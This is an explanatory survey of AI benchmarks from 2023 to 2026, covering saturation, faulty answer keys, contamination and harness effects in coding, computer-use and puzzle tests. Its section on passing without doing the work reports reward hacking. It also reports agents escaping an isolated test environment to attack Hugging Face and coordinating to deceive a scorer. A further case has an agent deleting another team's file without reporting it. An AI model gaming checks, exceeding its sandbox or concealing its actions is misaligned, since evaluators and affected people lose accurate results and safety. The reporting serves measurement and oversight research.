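# AI capability benchmarks from 2023 to 2026: from coding tests to robots, human imitation and discovery

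## What a benchmark measures and how it stops being useful

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The tasks can be exam questions, programming exercises, games or household chores for a robot. Developers publish scores when they release a system, and those scores influence decisions about what to buy and what to regulate. Many of the best-known benchmarks are for language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to a request.

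Benchmarks become less useful as scores on them level off. *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI about that year's AI Index, its annual survey of the field, reported that scores had almost stopped improving on most of some 50 older tests. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by 0.1 percentage points the year after. Between 2023 and 2026, scores also levelled off on the newer exams and coding exercises, and researchers began to build tests that used robots, human judges and unsolved problems.

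### From a question to a score

Suppose a test contains this question. A candle burns out inside a sealed glass jar that stands on a scale. Does the reading (A) rise, (B) fall, (C) stay the same, or (D) fall and then rise? The correct answer is C, because nothing enters or leaves the jar. A program sends the question to a language model and instructs it to end with the word "Answer" and a letter. The model writes a few lines about conservation of mass and ends with "Answer: C". A second program finds that line, compares the letter with the answer key and records a point if they match. A model that earns 170 points on 200 such questions scores 85%.

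A model that writes "so the reading does not change" and stops there has the physics right, but it gets no credit under the scoring rule that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses for questions of this kind. Some models score below random guessing for this reason alone.

The harness is the software around the model. It does almost nothing for the candle question, but in longer tests it gives the model tools, memory and a way to act, and can change the score substantially. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported that the OpenAI model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with the standard harness, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. A score therefore measures the model and harness together. If two models are tested with different harnesses, the difference in their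 scores may come entirely from the harnesses.

Most benchmarks also come with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The choice of group matters a good deal.

### The exams and exercises of 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the first test in its table of academic results was MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected its 15,908 questions from practice exams and other free online material, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. The questions are multiple choice because written answers are hard to grade. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought the test was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". Two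 and a half years later, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

Whether a score of 86.4% on MMLU is above human level depends on which people it is compared with. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on 95th-percentile scores on the real exams and an educated guess where no such scores existed. Scores are also nearing the maximum on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question. The top 15 models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) all score between 87% and 91.2%.

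HumanEval was the standard test for programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 164 small Python exercises, written by hand. Each exercise gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, such as return a list with every number increased by one, and the model writes the code. A program then runs the code against a set of checks, 7.7 per exercise on average, and the answer counts as correct only if it passes them all.

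Under this scoring rule, a model's score depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model makes n attempts at an exercise and c of them pass, the chance that k of those attempts, drawn at random, include at least one success is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 20 successes in 200 attempts, the chance is 10% for one attempt and about 66% for ten. Codex, OpenAI's coding model at the time, solved 28.8% of the exercises with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

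GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval in March 2023. By October, *L2MAC* (2023) reported 90.2% for GPT-4 in a harness that coordinates several agents. Some of the success in those years was due to weak tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) tested models' answers more rigorously, and single-attempt scores fell by as much as 19.3% because some programs that had passed were wrong. The AI Index Report 2026 no longer includes HumanEval among its coding tests.

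GPQA, released in late 2023, was meant to remain difficult as models improved. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote graduate-level questions that a web search would not settle, and other specialists tried to answer them. NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, an undated post by one of GPQA's builders, puts its cost at about $120,000. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a filtered set of 198 questions. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass the expert baseline of 81.2% that the AI Index uses, scoring 87.7% in late 2024. GPT-6 Astra now leads on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page with 96.3%.

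That page gives a different expert score, 65%, which makes the models' lead look larger. But according to the NYU post, experts scored 65% on the whole collection before any filtering, so it is the wrong baseline for the 198 questions in Diamond.

### Saturation, wrong keys and leaked questions

The testing company Vals AI no longer runs *GPQA Diamond* on new models because, it says, performance has saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the differences among the top systems are too small to tell from chance and their scores are also close to the highest the test seems to allow. If the top systems have similar but low scores, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, since a new kind of model may still pull ahead. A test can also remain unsaturated after systems reach human level, because two systems can both beat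 the experts and still differ clearly from each other.

Benchmark scores depend partly on chance, because any test is a sample of the questions its builders could have asked. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a score s on n questions is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). At 95% on 198 questions, it is about 1.5 percentage points for one system and 2.2 points for the difference between two systems scoring at that level. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least almost twice the standard error of the difference, or about 4.3 points here. The top three systems in Vals AI's ranking on 1 September 2026 scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a gap of about one and a half questions between first and third place.

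Random variation is even larger at lower scores. Epoch AI measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8% on the same test, with a standard error of 2.6 points, so Google's own figure of 86.4% is consistent with that result.

More questions would shrink the standard error, but they would not help with wrong answer keys. On a 100-question test with five wrong keys, a system that knows every answer scores 95. A weaker system can also score 95 if it gets 93 of the 95 sound questions right and happens to give the same wrong answer as the key on two of the faulty ones. A system can score above 95 only by matching wrong keys, at least one for a score of 96 and at least three for a score of 98, so nobody can tell from those two scores which system knows more.

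An error rate of 5% is realistic. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 5,700 questions, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. One question refers to a missing "equation 16". In another, on formal logic, a formula is marked correct but the same formula without its brackets is marked wrong. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked were faulty. When they counted only the sound virology questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to joint first.

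*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar upset on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second after corrections. The paper puts the share of invalid questions at about 5%, although the annotations in its own experiment mark 88 of 997 as invalid, or about 9%. Its statistical method flags questions that strong systems tend to miss and weaker ones get right, and 42% of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. The AI Index Report 2026 misreports this figure as the share of all GSM8K questions that are invalid.

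The NYU post treats such errors as a minor problem, which is persuasive up to a point. Scores below the ceiling that the errors create are still meaningful, so a test with some wrong answer keys loses only its upper range. Above the ceiling, gains come largely from predicting question writers' mistakes. The post puts the ceiling for the full GPQA collection at about 74%, the rate at which experts agreed with the question writers, excluding mistakes the experts admitted. Diamond keeps only the questions that survived this check, so its ceiling is higher, though the post can only guess how high. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on Diamond, so either very few of the 198 questions are faulty or the model is good at working out what the faulty ones were supposed to ask.

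A system can also match a wrong answer key because it has seen the key. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and it is hard to prevent because models learn from the public internet, where many test questions come from. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplied Codex's training data, already had more than ten public collections of solutions to one popular series of contest problems. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, another large test, had got into GPT-4's training data, and left BIG-bench out of its results. Faulty questions can sometimes reveal contamination. In law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found models that matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, which suggests that the models had memorised the key.

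### The old recipe

MMLU, HumanEval and GPQA share four features, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026). Their tasks are text only, take an expert a few hours at most, are easy for a program to grade, and are within reach of human experts, who start out ahead of the models. Epoch AI considers this design obsolete and advises test builders to drop at least one of the four features. Doing so generally requires more time and money per test, though the increase depends on which feature is dropped.

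Benchmarks that go beyond text add pictures, sound or a physical body. For one picture-based test, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual where each part is first used. The best models scored around 40%, and people seem to need well under half an hour to do it. One person can put together a test like this in a week. Tests in which a machine has to move real objects are harder to make. Rooms and robots differ, and there may be many acceptable ways to do a task, so, as the AI Index Report 2026 points out, results are hard to score consistently.

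Benchmarks can move to longer tasks and still use text and automatic grading. SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software projects, was an early example. Epoch AI has in mind software projects that would take a person weeks, or long runs of a card game in which a player ought to improve. Longer tasks make human baselines expensive. GPQA paid its experts almost $100 an hour for roughly two hours of work per question; at that rate, one person's attempt at a two-week task would cost about $8,000. Length also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a very long input, Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%, up from earlier scores below 40%, and Epoch AI suspects that this type of test is near the end of its usefulness.

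Test builders who give up easy grading can use work with no single right answer, such as an article or a legal analysis. Somebody has to judge that work, and judges are slow and disagree. Epoch AI suggests using judges who already evaluate people's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official graders marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants', and Epoch AI would like paper awards and short-story contests to do something similar. It expects the results to be messier and in many ways more informative.

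The remaining option is to set tasks that human experts cannot do. These can still be graded automatically if a solution is easier to check than to find, as with some open problems in mathematics, or if the aim is to make a program run faster than anyone has so far. Such tasks are hard to devise. A percentage score also loses much of its meaning when there are only a few tasks and each has to be examined on its own. There is also no human score against which to judge a partial success.

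Test builders have moved in three main directions since 2023. Tests of physical action require a simulated or real robot to move things through a room, so they are no longer text-based and are usually harder to grade. Tests of imitation use people instead of an answer key. Judges try to tell a machine from a person, or researchers measure how well a machine can predict, play with or persuade people. Tests of discovery use problems that nobody could solve when the test builders chose them. Tests of coding and office work on a computer resemble earlier benchmarks more closely, with mostly automatic grading, but their tasks keep getting longer.

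## Coding tests graded by software

Each HumanEval exercise is to write one short function from scratch, but professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests that kind of work using the public history of real projects on GitHub. GitHub users describe faults in a program in posts called issues. A programmer then proposes a code change to fix the fault, usually with a few tests to show that the fix works.

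A model needs more than one reply to repair a large project, because it has to search through files, edit them, run the program and try again. Most systems that take these tests are therefore coding agents, which are language models in a harness that lets them write and run code over many steps.

### From an old bug to a test question

Each SWE-bench problem starts from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after the real fix, and are used to catch changes that break something else. A program applies the model's change and runs both sets of tests, and the model gets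 credit only if every test passes.

One of the problems comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of how a program is organised. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are labels stating what kind of value a variable should hold. In the user's short example, the variable `a` was labelled as text but had an empty default value, and the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". To solve the problem, a model has to find the code that writes these entries, make it read the type hints, and check that the type now appears.

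A model can do all of this and still score zero. The programmer who originally fixed the fault put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests start by importing a function with that name, which the issue doesn't mention. If the model has organised its code differently, the import fails and the test file stops before checking any diagrams.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

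OpenAI knew by 2024 that SWE-bench had flaws like this. Some tests were too specific, some issues were ambiguous, and some tests failed only because of the version of Python on the machine. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 it published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely reported Verified scores when they released models. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI re-examined the set, which still included the Pylint problem, to find out why.

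For the new audit, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of one specific solution, as in the Pylint case. In 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, a programmer working on SymPy, an algebra library, had fixed three faults at once in a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p). The SWE-bench description covers only one, that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. Models often fixed this fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had other kinds of faults.

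The 59.4% figure covers only problems that o3 found hard, where broken tests are likely to be more common. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, though the 362 problems outside the hard group may contain some faults too. If all 82 were impossible to solve, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost unsolvable. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests for that problem require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter of that name from around version 4.1 of Django and predicted that the hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

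OpenAI then looked for this kind of memory in three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the original fix, and 15 turns of conversation to get the tested model to reveal them. A judge model rated how much new information the tested model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the issue, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash recalled a fix to Django's rule for valid usernames when given only the problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the deleted code word for word.

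OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores and urged other developers to do the same. The examples leave little doubt that contamination occurred, but they do not establish how much it raised scores. OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model could recall, and persistent questioning may lead a model to recall material it does not use when working on the code normally.

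Another reason the ranking of the leading agents was unreliable is that their scores were too close together. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-scored previously released runs and found that the scores of adjacent agents in Verified's top ten differed by less than the errors in its tests. Correcting those errors changed the order of adjacent agents no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did.

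### SWE-Bench Pro lasts eight months

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and come from both public and private projects, but each one still hides the tests for a past code change and asks a model to write the change again. OpenAI had found some contamination in Pro too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

Scores on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and described the results in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. OpenAI reviewed these tasks in two ways:

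- Agents based on Codex, which is now the name of OpenAI's coding agent, opened each project, ran the tests and studied failed attempts. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

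OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty overall. Many of the faults also appeared in Verified, such as tests that accept only one particular solution and instructions that omit a requirement. Some instructions were misleading. Some tests also checked so little that an unfinished change could pass, which raises scores. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

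Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed. But the engineers saw only tasks that had already raised suspicion, which may have made them more likely to find fault.

Depending on the count, 23% to 25% of the benchmark's tasks have faults that should cause correct work to fail, not including tasks whose tests check too little. A model that failed all of these faulty tasks could score at most about 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, even though following the instructions should not have been enough. It may have guessed well, remembered the original code or found a way around the tests, but the audit does not distinguish between these explanations.

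OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. It says both benchmarks failed because programmers wrote the issues and tests for each other, often in the middle of long discussions. A test written to accompany a change only has to confirm that the change works, so it may not accept every other correct solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models.

OpenAI also competes on the benchmarks it audited, so it could gain by discrediting a test on which its rivals do well. It chose which Verified problems to review based on o3's failures, so it would have missed a faulty test that o3 passed and other companies' models failed. Still, the audits do not seem very self-serving, since OpenAI published evidence against its own GPT-5.2 and retracted its own advice within months. Much of the evidence can also be checked. For example, anyone can download the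 Pylint tests and see the import that causes the problem.

### Passing without doing the work

Suppose a test checks that a function returns 9 when given 3 and 25 when given 5. An agent can pass by writing a function that squares any number, or one that returns the right answers for only those two inputs. If the agent can access the test file, it can also edit the test. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes the check without doing what the task was meant to require.

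*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents contest-style programming problems in a setting where both tricks were easy, and compared ways of detecting them. A language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

SWE-bench's hidden tests make it difficult to write code that fits only the test cases, but an agent can still look up the answer, since every later version of the project contains the fix. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counts this as cheating even if nobody told the agent not to do it, because the evaluator's intent is what matters for a measurement. A test that an agent can solve by searching measures something other than programming ability and puts models that keep to the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but warned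 that its search could have missed others.

Models cheat often enough to matter. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In Vaid's experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which models explicitly justified the exploit in their reasoning in 72% of cheating episodes, often as legitimate problem-solving.

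*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during a test on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

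The broadest comparison of cheating rates is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

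GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, followed by the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. The four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, at 62.8%, followed by Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the worst models is too large to be due to chance.

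Given these rates, two models with the same coding score may have earned it differently, but the rates don't show how much to lower either score. The agent in the storage example did free up space, but it harmed another team, which a benchmark like SWE-bench would not detect. A model's rate in Gray Swan's scenarios also doesn't measure how often it gets away with cheating on a particular coding test. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but, as Faisal notes, it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

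### Terminal-Bench and its revisions

By late 2026 Terminal-Bench was one of the main coding benchmarks. A group led by Stanford and the Laude Institute, which funds computing research, first released it in May 2025. An agent is given a job to finish on a computer that it controls by typing commands. Jobs include writing and debugging code, configuring systems and, in later versions, producing engineering drawings, musical scores and formal proofs. The tests check only the final state of the computer, not how the agent reached it, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

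Terminal-Bench 2.0, from November 2025, had 89 tasks, each with a human-written solution. The best agents scored below 65% when *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced it. Half a year later, models clustered around 80% on version 2.1, a corrected version of the same tasks. In July 2026 the team replaced version 2.1 with version 3.0, which had 74 harder tasks, and in August they revised version 3.0 as version 4.0. The percentages below are for the same six models on each version. The version 4.0 scores come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, and the others come from Terminal-Bench.

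| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 33.8 | 44.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6 | 14.6 | 12.4 |

The best and worst of these models were nine points apart on version 2.1 and 32 points apart on version 4.0. The models already differed this much in ability, but the tasks in version 2.1 were too easy to show it.

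The table also shows how much maintenance can change a score. Fable 5 gained almost 11 points between versions 3.0 and 4.0, although the tasks came from the same set. According to Terminal-Bench, the team raised the time limit to eight hours for every task, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Every current model solved two of the removed tasks five times out of five, so removing those would lower scores. Some of Fable 5's failures on version 3.0 were therefore probably due to short time limits or faulty tasks. The other models' scores changed less, and some of those changes may be due to chance. Grok 4.5 also ran in a different harness, which could account for its fall.

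Terminal-Bench's developers treat it as software that needs regular upkeep, and they number each release according to how it affects earlier results. If a task or its time limit changes, agents have to attempt it again. If only the grading changes, the team can regrade old work because it keeps the files agents submit. Corrections to the documentation don't affect earlier results.

Several of their rules are meant to prevent cheating. Before accepting a task, they let one agent try to solve it and another try to cheat. When an agent finishes, its files go to a separate environment for grading, so it can't edit the tests. Agents may use the open internet, but their instructions forbid searching for solutions to the task. The team calls this instruction "surprisingly effective", though it still removed two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions had become public. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal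 Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's table for version 4.0 with 64.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both have 58.2%, but Astra's full run cost about $3,300 and Sol's about $600. The newest model in the table dates from 29 September 2026, so the ranking leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The top score rose by 20 points between Fable 5, released in June, and Opus 5.5, released in September.

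Each score has a margin of about three points for variation between runs, but the choice of tasks matters more because there are only 66. If the tasks are treated as a sample of the jobs the builders might have chosen, the standard error formula in the previous section gives up to 5.9 points for Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models fill the leaderboard's top eight places, provide some of the grants that pay for its experiments.

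### Private code and week-long projects

Other successors try to avoid public answers. In September 2026 Specific Labs released a benchmark of ten tasks from businesses' private code, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best of eight combinations of model and harness used Claude Fable 5.1 and scored 38.8%, according to Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). Because the code is private, models can't have read the solutions on the internet, but outsiders also can't inspect the code and tests as they can with the Pylint problem. Each task is worth ten percentage points, so one broken test could change the ranking.

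Meta's ProgramBench, from May 2026, uses programs whose source code is public but hides that code from the agent. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user instructions. It has six hours and a thousand steps to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to SQLite, a widely used database. The tests check only behaviour, so the agent can organise its code however it likes, which avoids the fault that ruined the Pylint problem. However, another AI agent wrote the tests. Vetto, a company that makes training and test tasks, has built its own set of 50 tasks with more checks for duplicated tests and opportunities to cheat.

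The newest agents attempt tasks that take far longer than six hours. In a demonstration for the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic's engineers asked the model to build a prototype operating system, the software that runs a computer's basic functions. *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 started with an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days. The result starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, file storage, login screen and network driver. The demonstration is impressive evidence that a week-long project is possible, but it isn't a benchmark result because the assignment had no pass rule and one success isn't enough to calculate a success rate.

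### What a pass leaves out

Running tests is a fast, repeatable way to check whether software behaves as required in the cases they cover. But a program can behave correctly and still be so badly organised that other programmers would rather rewrite it than work on it. A few newer benchmarks try to measure some of this. Snorkel AI lists one that measures how well agents design libraries (collections of reusable code) for other agents. Opus 5.5 leads it with 48.9%. Another benchmark changes the requirements as the work proceeds, and the best score there is 28.1%. On a third, Senior SWE-bench, the headline figure is a "tasteful solve rate", and Opus 5.5 scores 39.3%.

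A pass also doesn't show how well an agent did. If a program has to finish within one second, a version that takes 0.9 seconds and one that takes 0.05 seconds get the same mark. Hu found that this explains much of the apparent saturation of agent benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the top ten models have different contest scores, but they all tie when each run is graded only on whether it matched the median human. In a repeat of some Terminal-Bench runs, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests had measured and discarded.

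Hu proposes keeping the same tasks but grading by ratio. The score depends on the logarithm of how many times better a result is than a fixed, dated reference, so doubling a program's speed earns the same credit whether it was slow or fast before. Upper and lower limits keep one extreme result from dominating, and cost is reported separately. This method suits tasks that produce a number, such as a speed or a contest score. Repairing pyreverse's diagrams produces no such number, so grading that task more fairly would require better tests, not graded credit.

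## Work and games carried out on a computer

Coding agents work almost entirely in text, from instructions that specify what to build. Much of the other work people do on computers involves graphical programs, incomplete requests, and documents that other people must be able to use. Newer benchmarks test these parts. One of them also does not state the goal, so the agent has to discover what counts as winning.

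### Clicking and typing

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives models control of a real Linux desktop with ordinary programs such as a spreadsheet, an email client and a web browser. The model receives a screenshot, a text description of what is on the screen, or both. It responds with a mouse or keyboard action, such as clicking at a certain point, then sees the new screen and acts again, for up to 15 steps in the first experiments. One of the 369 tasks is to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in the browser. When the model stops, a script written for that task checks the browser's cookie data to see whether they are gone. Thirty tasks are impossible, and the model gets credit for recognising that.

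Computer science students who had never used the programs completed 72.4% of the tasks, typically in about two minutes each. The best model Xie and colleagues tested for their April 2024 paper, GPT-4, completed 12.2%. By June 2026 five leading models scored between 78.7% and 85.4%, according to a table in R&D World (2026).

All five beat the students, but the comparison is inexact. The students worked on the original tasks, while the models took OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version dated to July 2025 on XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page. Some of the students' failures may have been due to task faults that have since been fixed. R&D World notes that the 2026 figures also reflect harness changes that repaired the zoom tool and greatly raised the limit on how much text the model may write.

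Scores have little room left to rise. The top four models, all from Anthropic, are within two points of each other, about the standard error of a single score on this many tasks. Epoch AI reviewed the whole benchmark when the best score was just under 70%, and judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. If those tasks are still in the benchmark and correct work fails on them, the highest possible score is about 90%.

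OSWorld also adds less to coding tests than it appears to. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only typed commands, and that in another 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. For example, a model asked to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it can write a few lines of Python and barely use the spreadsheet program. Some checks are as loose as those in coding tests. In one task, a user finds the cells too big at 260% zoom and wants to zoom out a little, but an agent passes even if it zooms out to 10%, which makes the cells unreadable.

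### Longer jobs and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced these short tasks with 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one job, an expense claim, the agent has to follow a written guide to an old reimbursement website, pick the right amount out of messy receipts and trace the order through email and bank records. A new email arrives partway through and changes what should go in the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can settle, so the agent has to ask. A program plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

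Each job has 27 checkpoints on average, and a program compares the computer's final state with all of them to produce two scores. The full success rate counts only jobs in which the agent met every checkpoint, while partial credit also counts unfinished work. An agent that missed one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every job would get 96% partial credit and a full success rate of zero. Both scores are useful, but an employer who receives an expense claim with the wrong amount will care mostly about full success.

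Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored over 83% on the old tasks, fully completed 20.6% of the new ones and earned 54.8% partial credit. GPT-5.5 levelled off at fully completing around 13%, using less than a fifth as much text. The agents could operate the programs well enough, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work.

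Scores have risen since then, but it is hard to tell by how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, reports 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. These scores include partial credit, so the comparable earlier score is 54.8%, not 20.6%. They also come from a subset of jobs that work without internet access. The gain is probably large, but a partial-credit score of 72.6% doesn't show how many jobs were finished, so it is too early to call OSWorld 2.0 nearly saturated.

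### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two editions, a model must work out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, suspects that developers have trained their models, intentionally or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the numbers that ARC puzzles use for them, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. GPT-6 Astra now scores 95% on the second edition.

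The third edition, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses games instead. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though not every game uses all of these. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rejected any level that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from some opening levels. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The rest are harder and work differently, so practising on the public ones should help less.

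An agent's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a person typically takes to finish the level and a is the number the agent takes. The ratio h/a is capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the score. An agent that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an agent matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%.

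Ten members of the public tried each game, and h is the median number of actions among those who finished the level. A score of 100% therefore means finishing every level of every game in as few actions as the median tester who finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records for the public games that the average tester would score 48%.

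When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. A model that matched people on only the first and easiest level of each five-level game would have scored 6.7%, so the models were mostly failing even the first level. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter.

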